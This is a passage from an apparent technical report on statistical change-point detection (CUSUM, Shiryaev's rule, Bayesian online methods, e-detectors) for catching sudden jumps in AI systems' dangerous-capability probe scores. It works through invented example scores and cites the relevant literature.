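CUSUM was in use for years before the mathematician Gary Lorden first proved how good it was. Much of his early research on the subject came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024).

*Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) judges detectors by their worst-case delay. This is the largest average delay across all possible dates of the change and all possible series of earlier scores that have not yet raised an alarm. The best detector has the smallest worst-case delay among those whose false alarms are at least γ apart on average. CUSUM's average delay is longest when its sum is zero at the time of the jump, because any higher sum is closer to the alarm threshold. The figure of 10.4 days assumes a sum of zero, so it is the worst-case average.

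Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the best possible one tends to 1 as false alarms become rarer. Moustakides (1986) proved a stronger result in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*. No detector with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM, however frequent the false alarms are.

*Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes a less pessimistic version of Lorden's criterion, by the statistician Moshe Pollak. It still assumes the change comes on the worst possible date, but it averages over the scores that came before. Xie and colleagues report that CUSUM is also close to optimal under this version when false alarms are rare. If the goal is instead to maximise the chance of an alarm on the first score after the change, the best detector is the Shewhart chart.

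CUSUM's practical advantage over other detectors that use past scores can be small. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a two-sided CUSUM with an exponentially weighted moving average, which gives recent scores more weight than old ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the moving average takes 10.36 readings to detect a jump of one standard error, and CUSUM takes 10.38. This does not contradict Moustakides, because the comparison starts the moving average at the baseline. The moving average responds more slowly if a few scores that were low by chance have just pulled it below the baseline, whereas CUSUM's floor limits how far such scores can pull it down.

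The proofs assume that the scores are independent of one another and that their distributions before and after the change are known. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* makes the same assumptions. If the evaluator is wrong about the distribution after the change, the main effect is a longer delay. An error in the baseline can do more harm. If the evaluator sets the baseline at 20% when the true pass rate was 21% all along, the sum reaches the threshold about every 142 days without any jump. A baseline averaged over 64 days has a standard error of half a point, and if it is half a point too low, false alarms come about every 340 days instead of every 931. The example also assumes a fixed baseline, which ordinary progress would soon make out of date.

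The assumption that scores are independent is also doubtful. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that each interaction with a deployed model can influence later ones, because users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed results back into the system. Xie suggests looking for changes in how scores behave given what came before. Probes on a separate frozen copy would avoid much of this problem, but an overloaded server or a faulty grader could still affect scores for several days in a row.

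Even moderate correlation between daily scores makes false alarms more frequent. If each day's score has a correlation of 0.3 with the previous day's, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, an adjusted version of Siegmund's formula gives only about 100 days between false alarms. Raising h to about 9 would restore the original rate but increase the delay to about 17 days. Evaluators could estimate the part of the correlation that comes from the measuring process by scoring a frozen reference model every day.

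The theory also assumes that the change lasts. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) argues that average delay can be the wrong criterion for a temporary change, when an alarm after the change has ended may be of little use. Suppose an update raises the pass rate to 24% and another update reverses it five days later. Starting from zero, the sum would reach only about 2.5 on average, half the threshold, so CUSUM would usually miss the jump. To detect a jump this small within five days, the evaluator would have to accept more false alarms or test more items each day.

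## What do Bayesian change-point methods add?

Bayesian change-point methods calculate the probability that a jump has happened and update it after every score, whereas a CUSUM alarm comes with no such estimate. The Bayesian methods require a hazard rate, the assumed probability that a change happens in any one time step. An evaluator who expects about one jump a year would set it at 1/365 per day. So few jumps are on record that any figure is partly a guess. But a hazard rate also lets the evaluator include information that CUSUM does not use, such as the dates on which a developer changed the training data.

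### Shiryaev's rule

The mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved this version of the problem in 1963. Let p be the probability, given the scores so far, that the change has already happened, and let ρ be the hazard rate. The monitor first allows for a change since the last score:

q = p + (1 − p)ρ.

It then takes the new score into account through its likelihood ratio, L:

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q).

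The alarm goes off when p reaches a chosen level. The same update is simpler in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p). It adds ρ to the odds, divides the sum by 1 − ρ, and multiplies the result by L.

In the running example, where a jump raises the pass rate on 100 items from 20% to 24%, L for a score of 27% is (0.24/0.20)^27 × (0.76/0.80)^73, or about 3.25. With a hazard rate of 1/365 and p starting at zero, one such score raises the probability of a change to only 0.9%. If the score stays at 27%, the probability rises to 4%, 12%, 31%, 59% and 83% over the next five days. Five scores of 27% are together about 360 times as likely after a jump as before one, but there is still a 41% chance that nothing has changed, because the prior probability of a jump on any given day is only 1/365.

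Applied to the invented scores from the CUSUM example, in which the jump came between day 4 and day 5, the rule gives these probabilities:

| Day | Score | L | CUSUM sum | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 25% | 2.04 | 0.75 | 1.7% |
| 6 | 22% | 1.01 | 0.75 | 1.9% |
| 7 | 28% | 4.10 | 2.25 | 8.5% |
| 8 | 21% | 0.80 | 2.00 | 7.1% |
| 9 | 26% | 2.57 | 3.00 | 17% |
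| 10 | 24% | 1.61 | 3.50 | 25% |
| 11 | 27% | 3.25 | 4.75 | 52% |
| 12 | 25% | 2.04 | 5.50 (alarm) | 69% |

When CUSUM raises its alarm on day 12, the odds of a jump are only a little better than 2 to 1.

The right alarm level depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a delay. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025), a review, describes Shiryaev's criterion, which assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm and a loss of c to each reading taken after the change. Shiryaev proved that raising an alarm when p reaches a fixed level gives the lowest average loss if the scores are independent, their distributions before and after the change are known, and the hazard rate is constant. Under these conditions, an alarm level of 95% also guarantees that the alarm comes before the change at most 5% of the time.

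*Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations of the rule for a jump of one standard error, as in the running example, but with a hazard rate of 1/100. An alarm on the first score after the change counts as zero delay.

| Alarm level | Chance that the alarm is false | Average delay in readings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 6.9 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 99% | 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 99.9% | 0.056% | 18.6 |

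With one reading a day, raising the level from 80% to 90% adds about 2 days of delay and makes a false alarm about 6 percentage points less likely. That is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least as bad as 31 days of delay. Raising the level from 90% to 99% is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least as bad as 95 days of delay, and going on to 99.9% only if it is as bad as about 930 days. If a false alarm leads only to a two-week confirmatory evaluation, while a delay leaves a dangerous ability unnoticed, a level of 80% or lower seems reasonable.

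### Tracking the time since the last change

Shiryaev's rule looks for a single change of known size. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave a method that allows any number of changes and learns the new level from the data. Its hidden quantity is the run length, the time since the last change. The monitor keeps a probability for every possible run length, together with a summary of the scores since that run began. For a probe set, the summary is just the number of passes and failures. Each day, the monitor goes through five steps:

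1. **Predict.** For each run length, it calculates how probable today's score was, given only the earlier scores in that run.
2. **Grow.** It multiplies the run's probability by this figure and by 1 − H, where H is the hazard rate, and adds one day to the run length.
3. **Reset.** It multiplies each run's probability by the same predictive figure and by H instead, then adds up the results. The total goes to a run length of zero.
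4. **Rescale.** It divides all the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
5. **Update.** It adds today's passes and failures to the count for each surviving run. The new run starts with only the prior, the evaluator's assumption about which pass rates are plausible after a change.

The predictive step separates the runs. If the current run covers 200 quiet days, the predicted score is close to 20%. If it began a week ago, with scores around 25%, the predicted score is close to 25%. Each new score near 25% therefore moves probability from the long run to the short one. H can also depend on the run length, if the evaluator thinks a change becomes more or less likely as time passes.

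An evaluator can set an alarm on the total probability of all run lengths shorter than the time since the last scheduled evaluation. This is the probability that something has changed since anyone tested the system thoroughly. It works better than an alarm on the probability of a run length of zero, which would never go off. With a constant hazard rate, steps 3 and 4 always make that probability equal to H, whatever the score was, because an evaluator can't tell from one score whether a new run starts with the next one.

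The method also estimates when the change happened and how large it was. Suppose the evaluator applies it to the 12 invented scores, knows that the old pass rate was 20%, and considers any new rate between 20% and 30% equally plausible. On day 12, the probability of a change is about 49%. If there was a change, the most likely date is just before day 5, with a probability of only 23%, and there is an 83% chance that the new run began on one of days 2 to 7. The estimated new pass rate is 24.6%, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. CUSUM gives similar best estimates of the date and size, but not the uncertainty around them. If a developer saves a checkpoint every five hours, days 2 to 7 contain about 29 checkpoints, so examining only the one at the most likely date would probably miss the change.

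Control charts and Bayesian change-point models also work in sequence. *Change Point Estimation in Monitoring Survival Time* simulated CUSUM charts that track how long patients survive after heart surgery. After an alarm, a Bayesian model estimated when the change had happened, and did so significantly better than the chart alone.

The number of possible run lengths grows by one with every reading. To limit computation, Adams and MacKay suggest pruning (discarding) the least likely run lengths once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as 1 in 10,000. Many later versions keep only a fixed number of the likeliest candidates, so they can discard a date that looks unlikely soon after a change but would later have become the best candidate. In *Bagel*, Yang, Fearnhead and Grose (2026) measured the resulting error in simulated series of 1,000 readings. With 50 candidates and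 a change in the average, pruning shifted the estimated distribution of dates by about 104 readings from the exact answer. Their alternative, which merges neighbouring dates that imply similar levels after the change, shifted it by only 2.3 readings. Neither shortcut is necessary for a monitor with one score a day, since a computer can easily handle the 365 candidates that accumulate in a year.

### How much depends on the assumptions

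The hazard rate has a large effect on the reported probability. Under Shiryaev's rule, the same 12 scores give very different results:

| Assumed frequency of jumps | Probability of a change on day 12 |
|---|---|
| Once a month | 97% |
| Once a year | 69% |
| Once a decade | 18% |

A wrong hazard rate has a smaller effect on the timing of an alarm. After a jump from 20% to 24%, the odds that a change has occurred grow by a factor of about 1.6 a day, so a hazard rate that is ten times too low delays the alarm by about five days.

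Assuming too high a hazard rate causes false alarms instead. Suppose an evaluator assumes one jump a month and sets the alarm level at 95%, expecting at most 5% of alarms to be false. That expectation depends on the assumed hazard rate being right. In the running example, false alarms would come about every 730 days. If real jumps come only once a decade, there will be about five false alarms for each real jump, and about 83% of the alarms will be false.

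*Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) also finds that predictions can depend strongly on this choice, and extends the method to learn the hazard rate from the data. This helps when changes are frequent, but when jumps are rare there is little data to learn from. For example, a year without a jump is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any hazard rate from zero to about 1 in 120 per day.

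Another remedy is to avoid choosing a hazard rate at all. As ρ shrinks towards zero, the odds divided by ρ approach a quantity R, which follows the rule

new R = (1 + R)L.

The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure raises an alarm when R reaches a threshold. If nothing has changed, the average value of R after t days is exactly t, so a threshold of 500 guarantees an average of at least 500 days between false alarms. In the invented series, R is 393 on day 11 and 803 on day 12, so this threshold gives an alarm on day 12, the same day as CUSUM. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that no detector with the same minimum average time between false alarms has a smaller total delay, summed over all possible change dates. CUSUM instead minimizes the worst-case delay.

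Yang and colleagues keep the Bayesian model but set the alarm threshold by running the detector on data without a change. In their simulations, they chose a threshold that gave an alarm in 5% of unchanged series, each 2,000 readings long. The assumed overall probability of a change then has no effect on when the alarm goes off, because the calibrated threshold offsets it. Evaluators could calibrate a detector the same way with scores from a frozen reference model, as long as that model passes about as many items as the system they are monitoring.

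Even with calibration, an evaluator still needs a prior on the size of the change. When the evaluator knew that a jump would lead to a pass rate of 24%, the probability on day 12 that a jump had occurred was 69%. It was 49% when the evaluator allowed new pass rates between 20% and 30%, and about 9% when every pass rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, because the widest prior gives most of its weight to pass rates that fit the scores badly. An evaluator who wants to catch small jumps should therefore use a prior that concentrates on small jumps. *Change, dependence, and discovery* also notes that a fixed alarm level on p is no longer the optimal rule when the size of the change is unknown.

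### Outliers and correlated scores

A single faulty score can look like a change. Suppose a broken grader gives an unchanged system a score of 40% for one day. CUSUM's sum would rise by 4.5, just short of the threshold if it started at zero. Shiryaev's rule, which assumes a jump to 24%, would give a probability of change of about 16%. The online method with the widest prior would give about 92%, because that prior includes new pass rates near 40% and such a score would be very unlikely at the old rate. The widest prior is therefore the worst choice both for detecting a small jump quickly and for avoiding false alarms from a fault that looks like a large jump.

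*Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch, 2023) compares the standard online method with a robust version that gives extreme observations less weight, using Dow Jones share index prices from a day in April 2013. That day, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the index fell by 150 points within seconds before recovering. The standard method found three changes in the day's prices, while the robust version found none.

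Altamirano and colleagues also tested both methods on ten artificial series, each with 600 readings, six real changes and 2% outliers. About 60% of the changes reported by the standard method were real, compared with 91% for the robust version, which also found slightly more of the real changes. They conclude that robustness did not slow detection. The average delay was 1.6 readings for the robust version and 1.1 for the standard one, but with only ten series the difference could be chance. An earlier robust method, from *Doubly Robust Bayesian Inference for Non-Stationary Streaming Data with β-Divergences* (2018), gave similar results on measurements from a drilled well but took about ten times as long to run.

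A simpler remedy for evaluators, rarely available in finance, is to repeat the measurement. If the same checkpoint scores 20% on a second run of the probe set, the 92% probability falls to about 6%. If it scores 40% again, a one-off fault becomes much less likely, though a grader that is still broken would produce the same result.

Correlation between scores is harder to deal with. The standard online method treats scores within a run as independent, so it counts several high scores in a row as separate pieces of evidence even when they share a cause. Li, Wang and Gu (2023), in *Sequential Kalman filter for fast online changepoint detection in longitudinal health records*, extended the method to model the correlation within each run. They used it to look for COVID-19 infections in the records of dialysis patients, where only about 0.4% of observations fell within an infection, and it did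 better than a machine-learning classifier alone. An evaluator applying it to probe scores would need enough data from quiet periods to estimate how long disturbances last.

Some theoretical guarantees hold under weaker assumptions. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), Shiryaev's rule is still close to optimal for many kinds of dependent data when false alarms are rare, but the monitor must know how the data depend on one another. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* (2020) analyses a version of the online method that restarts after each detection. It proves limits on false alarms and delay without assuming that the distributions before and after the change are known. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) extends the analysis to categorical data, which would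 suit test items marked pass or fail. The user must still choose a tuning parameter that satisfies one condition for false alarms and another for delay.

### Raising the hazard rate at known events

A constant hazard rate makes a change equally likely on any day, but developers know when they have added a new data source, started a larger training run or given an agent new tools. Weather stations keep similar records of when someone moved the station or replaced a gauge, either of which can shift the measured temperature. Li, Lund and Hewaarachchi (2015), in *Multiple Changepoint Detection with Partial Information on Changepoint Times*, gave these dates a higher prior probability of being change points. This substantially improved how well they detected and dated shifts, although the records were incomplete and some recorded events had no effect. Their method analyses a finished series, but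 the dialysis study suggests using such information in live monitoring, by raising the hazard rate when local infections rise.

Suppose the developer in the running example made a major training change between day 4 and day 5, and the evaluator gave it a 5% chance of causing a jump. Under Shiryaev's rule, with the usual hazard rate on all other days, the probability that a jump has occurred reaches 64% on day 10 and 92% on day 12, instead of 25% and 69%. With an alarm level of 60%, the alarm comes two days sooner. If the training change has no effect, using the 5% estimate adds at most about 3.5 percentage points to the chance of a false alarm.

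The advantage depends on knowing when the effect would appear. In the grokking experiments, a model's ability to generalise appeared long after it had learned its training data. If the same 5% probability is spread over the following 30 days, it adds 0.17 percentage points a day to a normal daily hazard rate of 0.27%, and the alarm comes about a day sooner at best. A system that updates every five hours has no obvious events unless the developer can tell an unusual update from a routine one.

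Evaluators should also fix the hazard rate for each kind of event before they see the scores. If they raise it afterwards because a high score came in the same week as an update, they count that score twice. They should not set the rate to zero on days without an event, because p would then stay at zero until the next event, however high the scores were.

### Choosing between the methods

Speed is not a good reason to prefer a Bayesian detector with a constant hazard rate. By the approximation in *Quickest Change Detection*, the delay for a small false-alarm probability α is about

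ln(1/α) / (D + |ln(1 − ρ)|),

where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per score after the change. In the running example, D is about 0.48 and the hazard term is 0.003, so the prior shortens the delay by less than 1%. An alarm level of 60% would give false alarms about every 950 days, close to CUSUM's 931, and on the invented scores both detectors raise the alarm on day 12.

CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure is better when nobody can justify a hazard rate and the evaluator must commit to a particular false-alarm rate. An auditor can check either one by recalculating a single number from the published scores. Shiryaev's rule is better when the developer keeps a reliable record of training events, or when the people who receive the alarm need a probability to weigh against the downsides of acting. Giving them a range, such as the results assuming one jump a year and one a decade, is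 safer than giving a single figure.

Adams and MacKay's method is most useful when a system may change several times. Xie points out that after a real change, an evaluator may have to rebuild the statistical guarantees for the new conditions. CUSUM then needs a new baseline, which takes weeks of scores to estimate precisely, while Adams and MacKay's method starts estimating the new level from the first score after the change. Alternatively, evaluators can run it only after a CUSUM alarm, to decide which checkpoints to examine first. The false-alarm rate then depends only on CUSUM, and a poor choice of hazard rate can't delay the alarm.

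## What if capabilities are already rising, and many are watched at once?

The CUSUM example assumed that the pass rate stays at 20% until a jump lifts it to 24%, that errors are independent from day to day, and that there is only one series of scores. The first assumption would fail within weeks for a system that keeps learning, and the third fails from the start for an evaluator who tracks many dangerous skills. Statisticians have methods for handling each problem, but most of them make detection slower.

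### A baseline that rises

Suppose the system in the running example (20% pass rate, daily standard error of 4 points, k = 0.5, h = 5) improves by one percentage point a month and never jumps. For the first 60 days its average score is below 22%, so CUSUM's sum keeps falling back to zero. After that the sum grows, by slightly more each day. Without noise, it would be about u²/240 after u more days and would reach 5 when u is about 35, so the alarm would go off around day 95, when the pass rate is only 23%. With noise, lucky scores would usually set it off sooner. If the evaluator resets the sum and keeps the old baseline, the next alarm follows about two weeks later.

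The usual fix is to fit a straight line to past scores and monitor the residuals, the differences between the scores and the line. If the line is right, the residuals average zero until a jump, and CUSUM works as before. A trend break is harder to detect, because the residuals grow gradually. If the slope doubles from one point a month to two, they climb as slowly as the scores did in the first example, and the alarm again comes around day 95.

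*Fast Online Changepoint Detection* (2024) fits the baseline once, on a training period without a change, then adds up residuals over a fixed monitoring period. An evaluator could use the interval between two scheduled evaluations as the monitoring period. However, any error in the slope makes the baseline less accurate the further it is extended. A baseline fitted to 90 days of scores has a standard error of 2.2 points three months after the fit ends. If the baseline is too low by that much, false alarms come about once a month. With 180 days of scores, the standard error is 1.1 points, and an error of that size gives a false alarm about every four months.

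Refitting the line regularly keeps these errors small, but refitting it too often hides a real change by making it part of the baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five AI agents that learned from one another while the correct answers to some of their questions changed. A chart with fixed limits raised repeated alarms at this legitimate learning, while limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps mostly avoided them. But Helm and colleagues proved that, if readings are independent, a chart with a rolling window of w readings can detect a lasting shift only during the first w readings after it, because the window then contains only shifted readings and the new level looks normal. CUSUM has the same weakness when its baseline rolls, and a change that arrives slowly enough may never raise an alarm.

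In the running example, the window has to be surprisingly long. If the baseline is the average of the last w days, it absorbs a fraction s/w of the jump after s days. The sum grows only while more than half of the jump remains above the baseline, and it peaks at about w/8. A rolling straight line adapts faster because it fits the jump as the start of a steep trend. It absorbs the whole jump within a third of the window, and the sum peaks at about w/30.

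| Window | Alarm with a rolling average | Alarm with a rolling line |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None (sum peaks at 3.8) | None (sum peaks at 1.0) |
| 60 days | After 13 days | None (sum peaks at 2.0) |
| 90 days | After 11 days | None (sum peaks at 3.0) |
| 180 days | After 11 days | After 14 days |
| 365 days | After 10 days | After 11 days |

These figures ignore noise, which would sometimes push a sum over the threshold anyway. The rolling average looks better in the table but is unsuitable for a rising series, because when scores rise by a point a month, a 90-day average is always about 1.5 points too low.

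The evaluator can leave the most recent 30 days out of each fit, which gives CUSUM 30 days to respond before a jump starts to shift the baseline. With a 180-day window, this raises the standard error of the forecast only from about 0.6 to 0.75 points. The evaluator can also stop refitting while the cumulative sum is high, and keep the line from the last scheduled evaluation as a second reference to show the total change since then.

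### A jump of unknown size

In CUSUM, the evaluator chooses k to suit one size of jump. The generalised likelihood ratio method instead finds the size that best fits the data. For each possible starting day, it averages z (the score's distance from the baseline in standard errors) since that day. If the n values of z have a positive average m, the log-likelihood ratio for a jump of size m is nm²/2. The monitor raises an alarm when the largest ratio over all starting days passes a threshold.

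In the invented series from the CUSUM example, the eight scores from day 5 to day 12 average 1.19 standard errors above the baseline. The generalised ratio is therefore 8 × 1.19²/2, or about 5.6, which is the highest for any starting day and slightly above CUSUM's 5.5. The two are close because the scores happen to fit the jump that CUSUM was designed for. After a jump to 32%, or three standard errors above the baseline, the generalised ratio would grow by about 4.5 a day and CUSUM's sum by 2.5. But the generalised method needs a somewhat higher threshold, because chance fluctuations are more likely to resemble a jump when it searches over many sizes.

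The search grows with the series, so users often limit it to a recent window. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that this brings back the original difficulty, because the best window length depends on the size of the change, which is unknown. With a threshold of 6, a jump of one standard error needs about 12 scores and one of half a standard error needs about 48, so a 30-day window would usually miss the smaller jump.

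A monitor with one score a day can search the whole series. For faster streams, *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) uses an adaptive CUSUM that needs no search:

new S = max(0, S + mz − m²/2),

where m is a running estimate of the size of the change. The user chooses the smallest size worth detecting. If m is always 1, this is the ordinary CUSUM with k = 0.5. The study applies the rule to residuals from which it has already removed slow drift, so it deals with a moving baseline and an unknown size of change together.

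### Scores that depend on earlier scores

In the running example, a correlation of 0.3 between successive days' scores cuts the average time between false alarms from 938 days to about 100. One likely source of correlation in a continually learning system is that each checkpoint starts from the last one's weights and shares its small strengths and weaknesses. CUSUM is vulnerable to correlation because it adds scores up. The variance of the sum of n independent daily scores is n, in squared standard errors. With a correlation of 0.3 that fades geometrically over longer gaps, the variance approaches n × 1.3/0.7, or 1.86n. Long lucky runs become more common, and because the false-alarm rate depends exponentially on the threshold, this modest increase in variance makes false alarms much more frequent.

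To remove the correlation, the monitor can predict each day's deviation from the baseline as 0.3 times the previous day's and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, note that working with the errors turns the problem into the ordinary one with independent data if a change affects only the level of such a series, and not the correlation.

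But the jump also becomes smaller. The prediction error contains the full 4 points on the first day after the jump. After that, the prediction includes 30% of the jump, so only 2.8 points remain in the error. Dyer, Adams and Conerly (2002), in *A Simulation Study Of The Impact Of Forecast Recovery For Control Charts*, measured how much this effect, which they call forecast recovery, slows detection. They set their charts to give a false alarm about every 300 readings and added a shift as large as the standard deviation of the prediction errors. With a correlation of 0.475, a moving-average chart took 21 readings to detect the shift. With a correlation of 0.95, only 5% of the shift remained after the first reading, and detection took 194 readings, not much sooner than a false alarm.

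In the running example, CUSUM on the prediction errors would take about 16 days to detect the jump at the original false-alarm rate, compared with about 17 days if the evaluator instead raised the threshold on the raw scores. Modelling the correlation therefore speeds up detection only slightly. Its main advantage is that the evaluator can calculate the false-alarm rate.

The simple prediction rule may not fit probe scores well. *EWMA and CUSUM Control Charts in the Presence of Correlation* (1997) studies a more realistic case, a correlated series with independent error in each reading. Probe scores probably have this form, since a server problem can last for days, while luck in which items a system passes varies independently from run to run. If nobody knows the right statistical model, evaluators can set the threshold by block bootstrap, as in *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number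 observations* (2021). They cut a quiet stretch of past scores into blocks of consecutive days and join randomly chosen blocks into long artificial series. They adjust the threshold until false alarms on these series are as rare as they want. The blocks must be longer than a typical disturbance, and a short record will contain too few disturbances to be representative.

*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) offers perhaps the most natural model for a continually learning system. The true level takes a small random step at every reading, the noise is correlated, and occasionally there is an abrupt change. The method counts a step as abrupt if it exceeds √β times the typical step, where β is a penalty for each reported change, so with β = 16 a jump must be more than four times the typical step. On about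 4,000 measurements of rock from a borehole, a standard method that assumed a constant level between changes and independent noise reported far too many changes, while the new method gave a much more plausible set. The new method analyses a finished series, so it would suit a review of past scores better than a live alarm.

### Fifty skills at once

Suppose an evaluator tracks 50 skills, each with its own 100 items a day and its own CUSUM. Each chart gives a false alarm every 938 days on average, so together they give one about every 19 days. To bring the overall rate back to one every 938 days, each chart must average 50 × 938, or 46,900, days between false alarms. By Siegmund's approximation, this requires raising the threshold h from 5 to about 8.9, which lengthens the delay in detecting a jump of one standard error from about 10 days to 18.

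| Number of series | Days between false alarms at h = 5 | h that restores 938 days | Delay at the higher h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 938 | 5 | 10 days |
| 10 | 94 | 7.3 | 15 days |
| 50 | 19 | 8.9 | 18 days |
| 500 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 23 days |

Each tenfold increase in the number of series adds less than five days to the delay. The number of test items is a bigger obstacle, since 50 skills need 5,000 items a day. Splitting the original 100 items among the 50 skills would leave two per skill, and each skill's score would have a standard error of 28 points.

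Separate charts work best when a jump affects one skill, but pooling the scores is faster when it affects many. If errors are independent, a one-standard-error jump in a single skill moves the average of all 50 by only 0.14 of the average's own standard error. A CUSUM on the average, designed for that shift, would take about 164 days to detect it. The delay falls to 18 days with five skills affected and to about 6 with ten. Separate charts also get faster as more skills improve, because the first one to reach the threshold raises the alarm.

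The motor study monitors each temperature sensor separately and uses the highest sum to catch a single hotspot. For AI capabilities, adding a chart of the average also makes sense, since going from 50 charts to 51 lengthens the delay by less than an hour. Evaluators could also add charts for groups of related skills, such as the stages of a cyberattack, provided they choose the groups before seeing the scores.

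### Evidence as winnings in a fair bet

These thresholds all rely on a model of the noise. Shin and colleagues introduced e-detectors, which control false alarms under weaker assumptions. Suppose someone bets £1 every day that the system has just improved, and leaves all earlier stakes and winnings in play. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so no stake grows on average. After t days the bettor has staked £t, and the total, M, is at most £t on average.

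An e-detector is any non-negative quantity with this property, including at moments that depend on the data. If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 938, then M is at least 938 at the alarm. Since M cannot outgrow the number of days on average, false alarms must be at least 938 days apart on average. The total follows the rule

new M = (1 + M) × payoff.

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts rule with a payoff in place of the likelihood ratio. For one test item, the payoff can be 1 + λ(x − 0.20), where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.25, a pass multiplies the money by 1.2 and a failure by 0.95, which are the likelihood ratios for a rise from 20% to 24%. The day's payoff is the product of the payoffs for its 100 items. On the invented scores, M is 803 on day 12, and one more score of 23% or higher would raise the alarm.

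The arithmetic is the same as before, but the guarantee covers more situations. It holds as long as the chance of a pass, given all earlier results, is never above 20%. The chance can vary below that limit, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how it varies. The limit can also rise over time, for example by one percentage point a month, so that ordinary progress does not count as evidence of a jump.

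Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight seasons of results from the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They tested whether the team's average points difference had risen from −1 or less to above 1, assuming only that no game would end with a difference of more than 80 points. They set the detector to average at least 1,000 games between false alarms, and it raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

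E-detectors do not require independent scores, but correlation can still cause false alarms. If a server problem keeps the pass rate at 22% for a week, the chance of a pass exceeds the limit and the bets become favourable. Raising the limit to 22% would prevent this, but evidence for a jump to 24% would then build up about four times more slowly.

An evaluator who doesn't know how large a jump will be can average several e-detectors, because the average is also an e-detector. For example, the evaluator can average three detectors designed for rises to 22%, 24% and 28%. In the worst case, one of them must reach three times the threshold by itself, which takes about two extra days after a jump to 24%. The 2022 review *Sequential change-point detection* describes such mixtures as the standard way to handle an unknown distribution after the change.

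Averaging also works across skills, even if their scores are correlated, provided each bet is fair given the earlier results for all the skills. With 50 equally weighted skills and a threshold of 938, one skill must reach 46,900 if the others contribute nothing. If five skills jump together, each needs to reach only 9,380, which takes about three fewer days. Giving the five most dangerous skills 10% of the weight each would speed up detection of a jump in any one of them by about three days, and delay it for each of the other 45 by about one day.

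### Learning what to bet on

Pass rates miss changes that nobody thought to score. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, an October paper, tried to detect changes in streams of text or images without specifying in advance what might change. Their bettor repeats four steps:

1. It estimates from past observations when a change might have happened.
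2. It trains a classifier to distinguish observations before that date from those after it.
3. It bets that the next observation will look like the later ones.
4. It compares the classifier's score for that observation with the average score for a fixed calibration set of 30 examples from before monitoring began, and wins or loses in proportion to the difference.

The bettor may change its strategy at any time, as long as it places each bet before seeing the next observation and never learns from the calibration set. With only 30 calibration examples the bets are not exactly fair, so Zhou and colleagues prove control of false alarms only in the limit of a large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough in simulations.

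One version of the bettor used embeddings, which represent a text or image as a list of numbers. Another asked a language model to propose yes-or-no questions whose answers might have changed, and an ensemble averaged the two. The researchers compared them with monitors that looked for a fixed kind of change. In the test on restaurant reviews, the share mentioning ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. In the tests on bird photographs, the share showing yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share showing white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. The last test used an AI scribe's draft clinical notes and doctors' edits to them, from before and after an update to the underlying model. The vendor had disclosed the date of the update but not its details.

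The question-based bettor was the fastest to detect the change in the reviews, and the ensemble was the fastest on the birds. On the clinical notes, where the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts, the ensemble and the embedding version were fastest. A fixed monitor that looked for comments on ambiance was slow to detect the change in the reviews, even though its designers knew what would change. The questions also helped explain the alarms. For example, after the scribe's update, doctors less often had to remove unnecessary material. The question-based version costs more, at a median of $13.59 for each stream of clinical notes. The researchers tested false alarms directly only for the versions without a language model.

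An evaluator could apply the same method to transcripts of a system's attempts at probe tasks, where a new way of solving problems might appear before the pass rate changes. Zhou and colleagues did not test this, and their bettor responds to any change, including a decline or a new writing style. The method also assumes that the stream is stable until the change. If a system improves steadily, the bettor will eventually learn to bet on that improvement and win. Replacing the calibration set with newer examples would prevent this, but it would also absorb jumps, as refitting a baseline too often does.

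## How well has change detection worked on real AI progress data?

Researchers have mostly tried change detection on finished series, such as the benchmark scores of successive models. This is easier than detecting a change as scores arrive, because later scores help show when the change happened. Even so, the results are mixed. Several analyses agree that progress sped up in 2024, but there is no such agreement about 2026.

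### A simulated doubling of the pace

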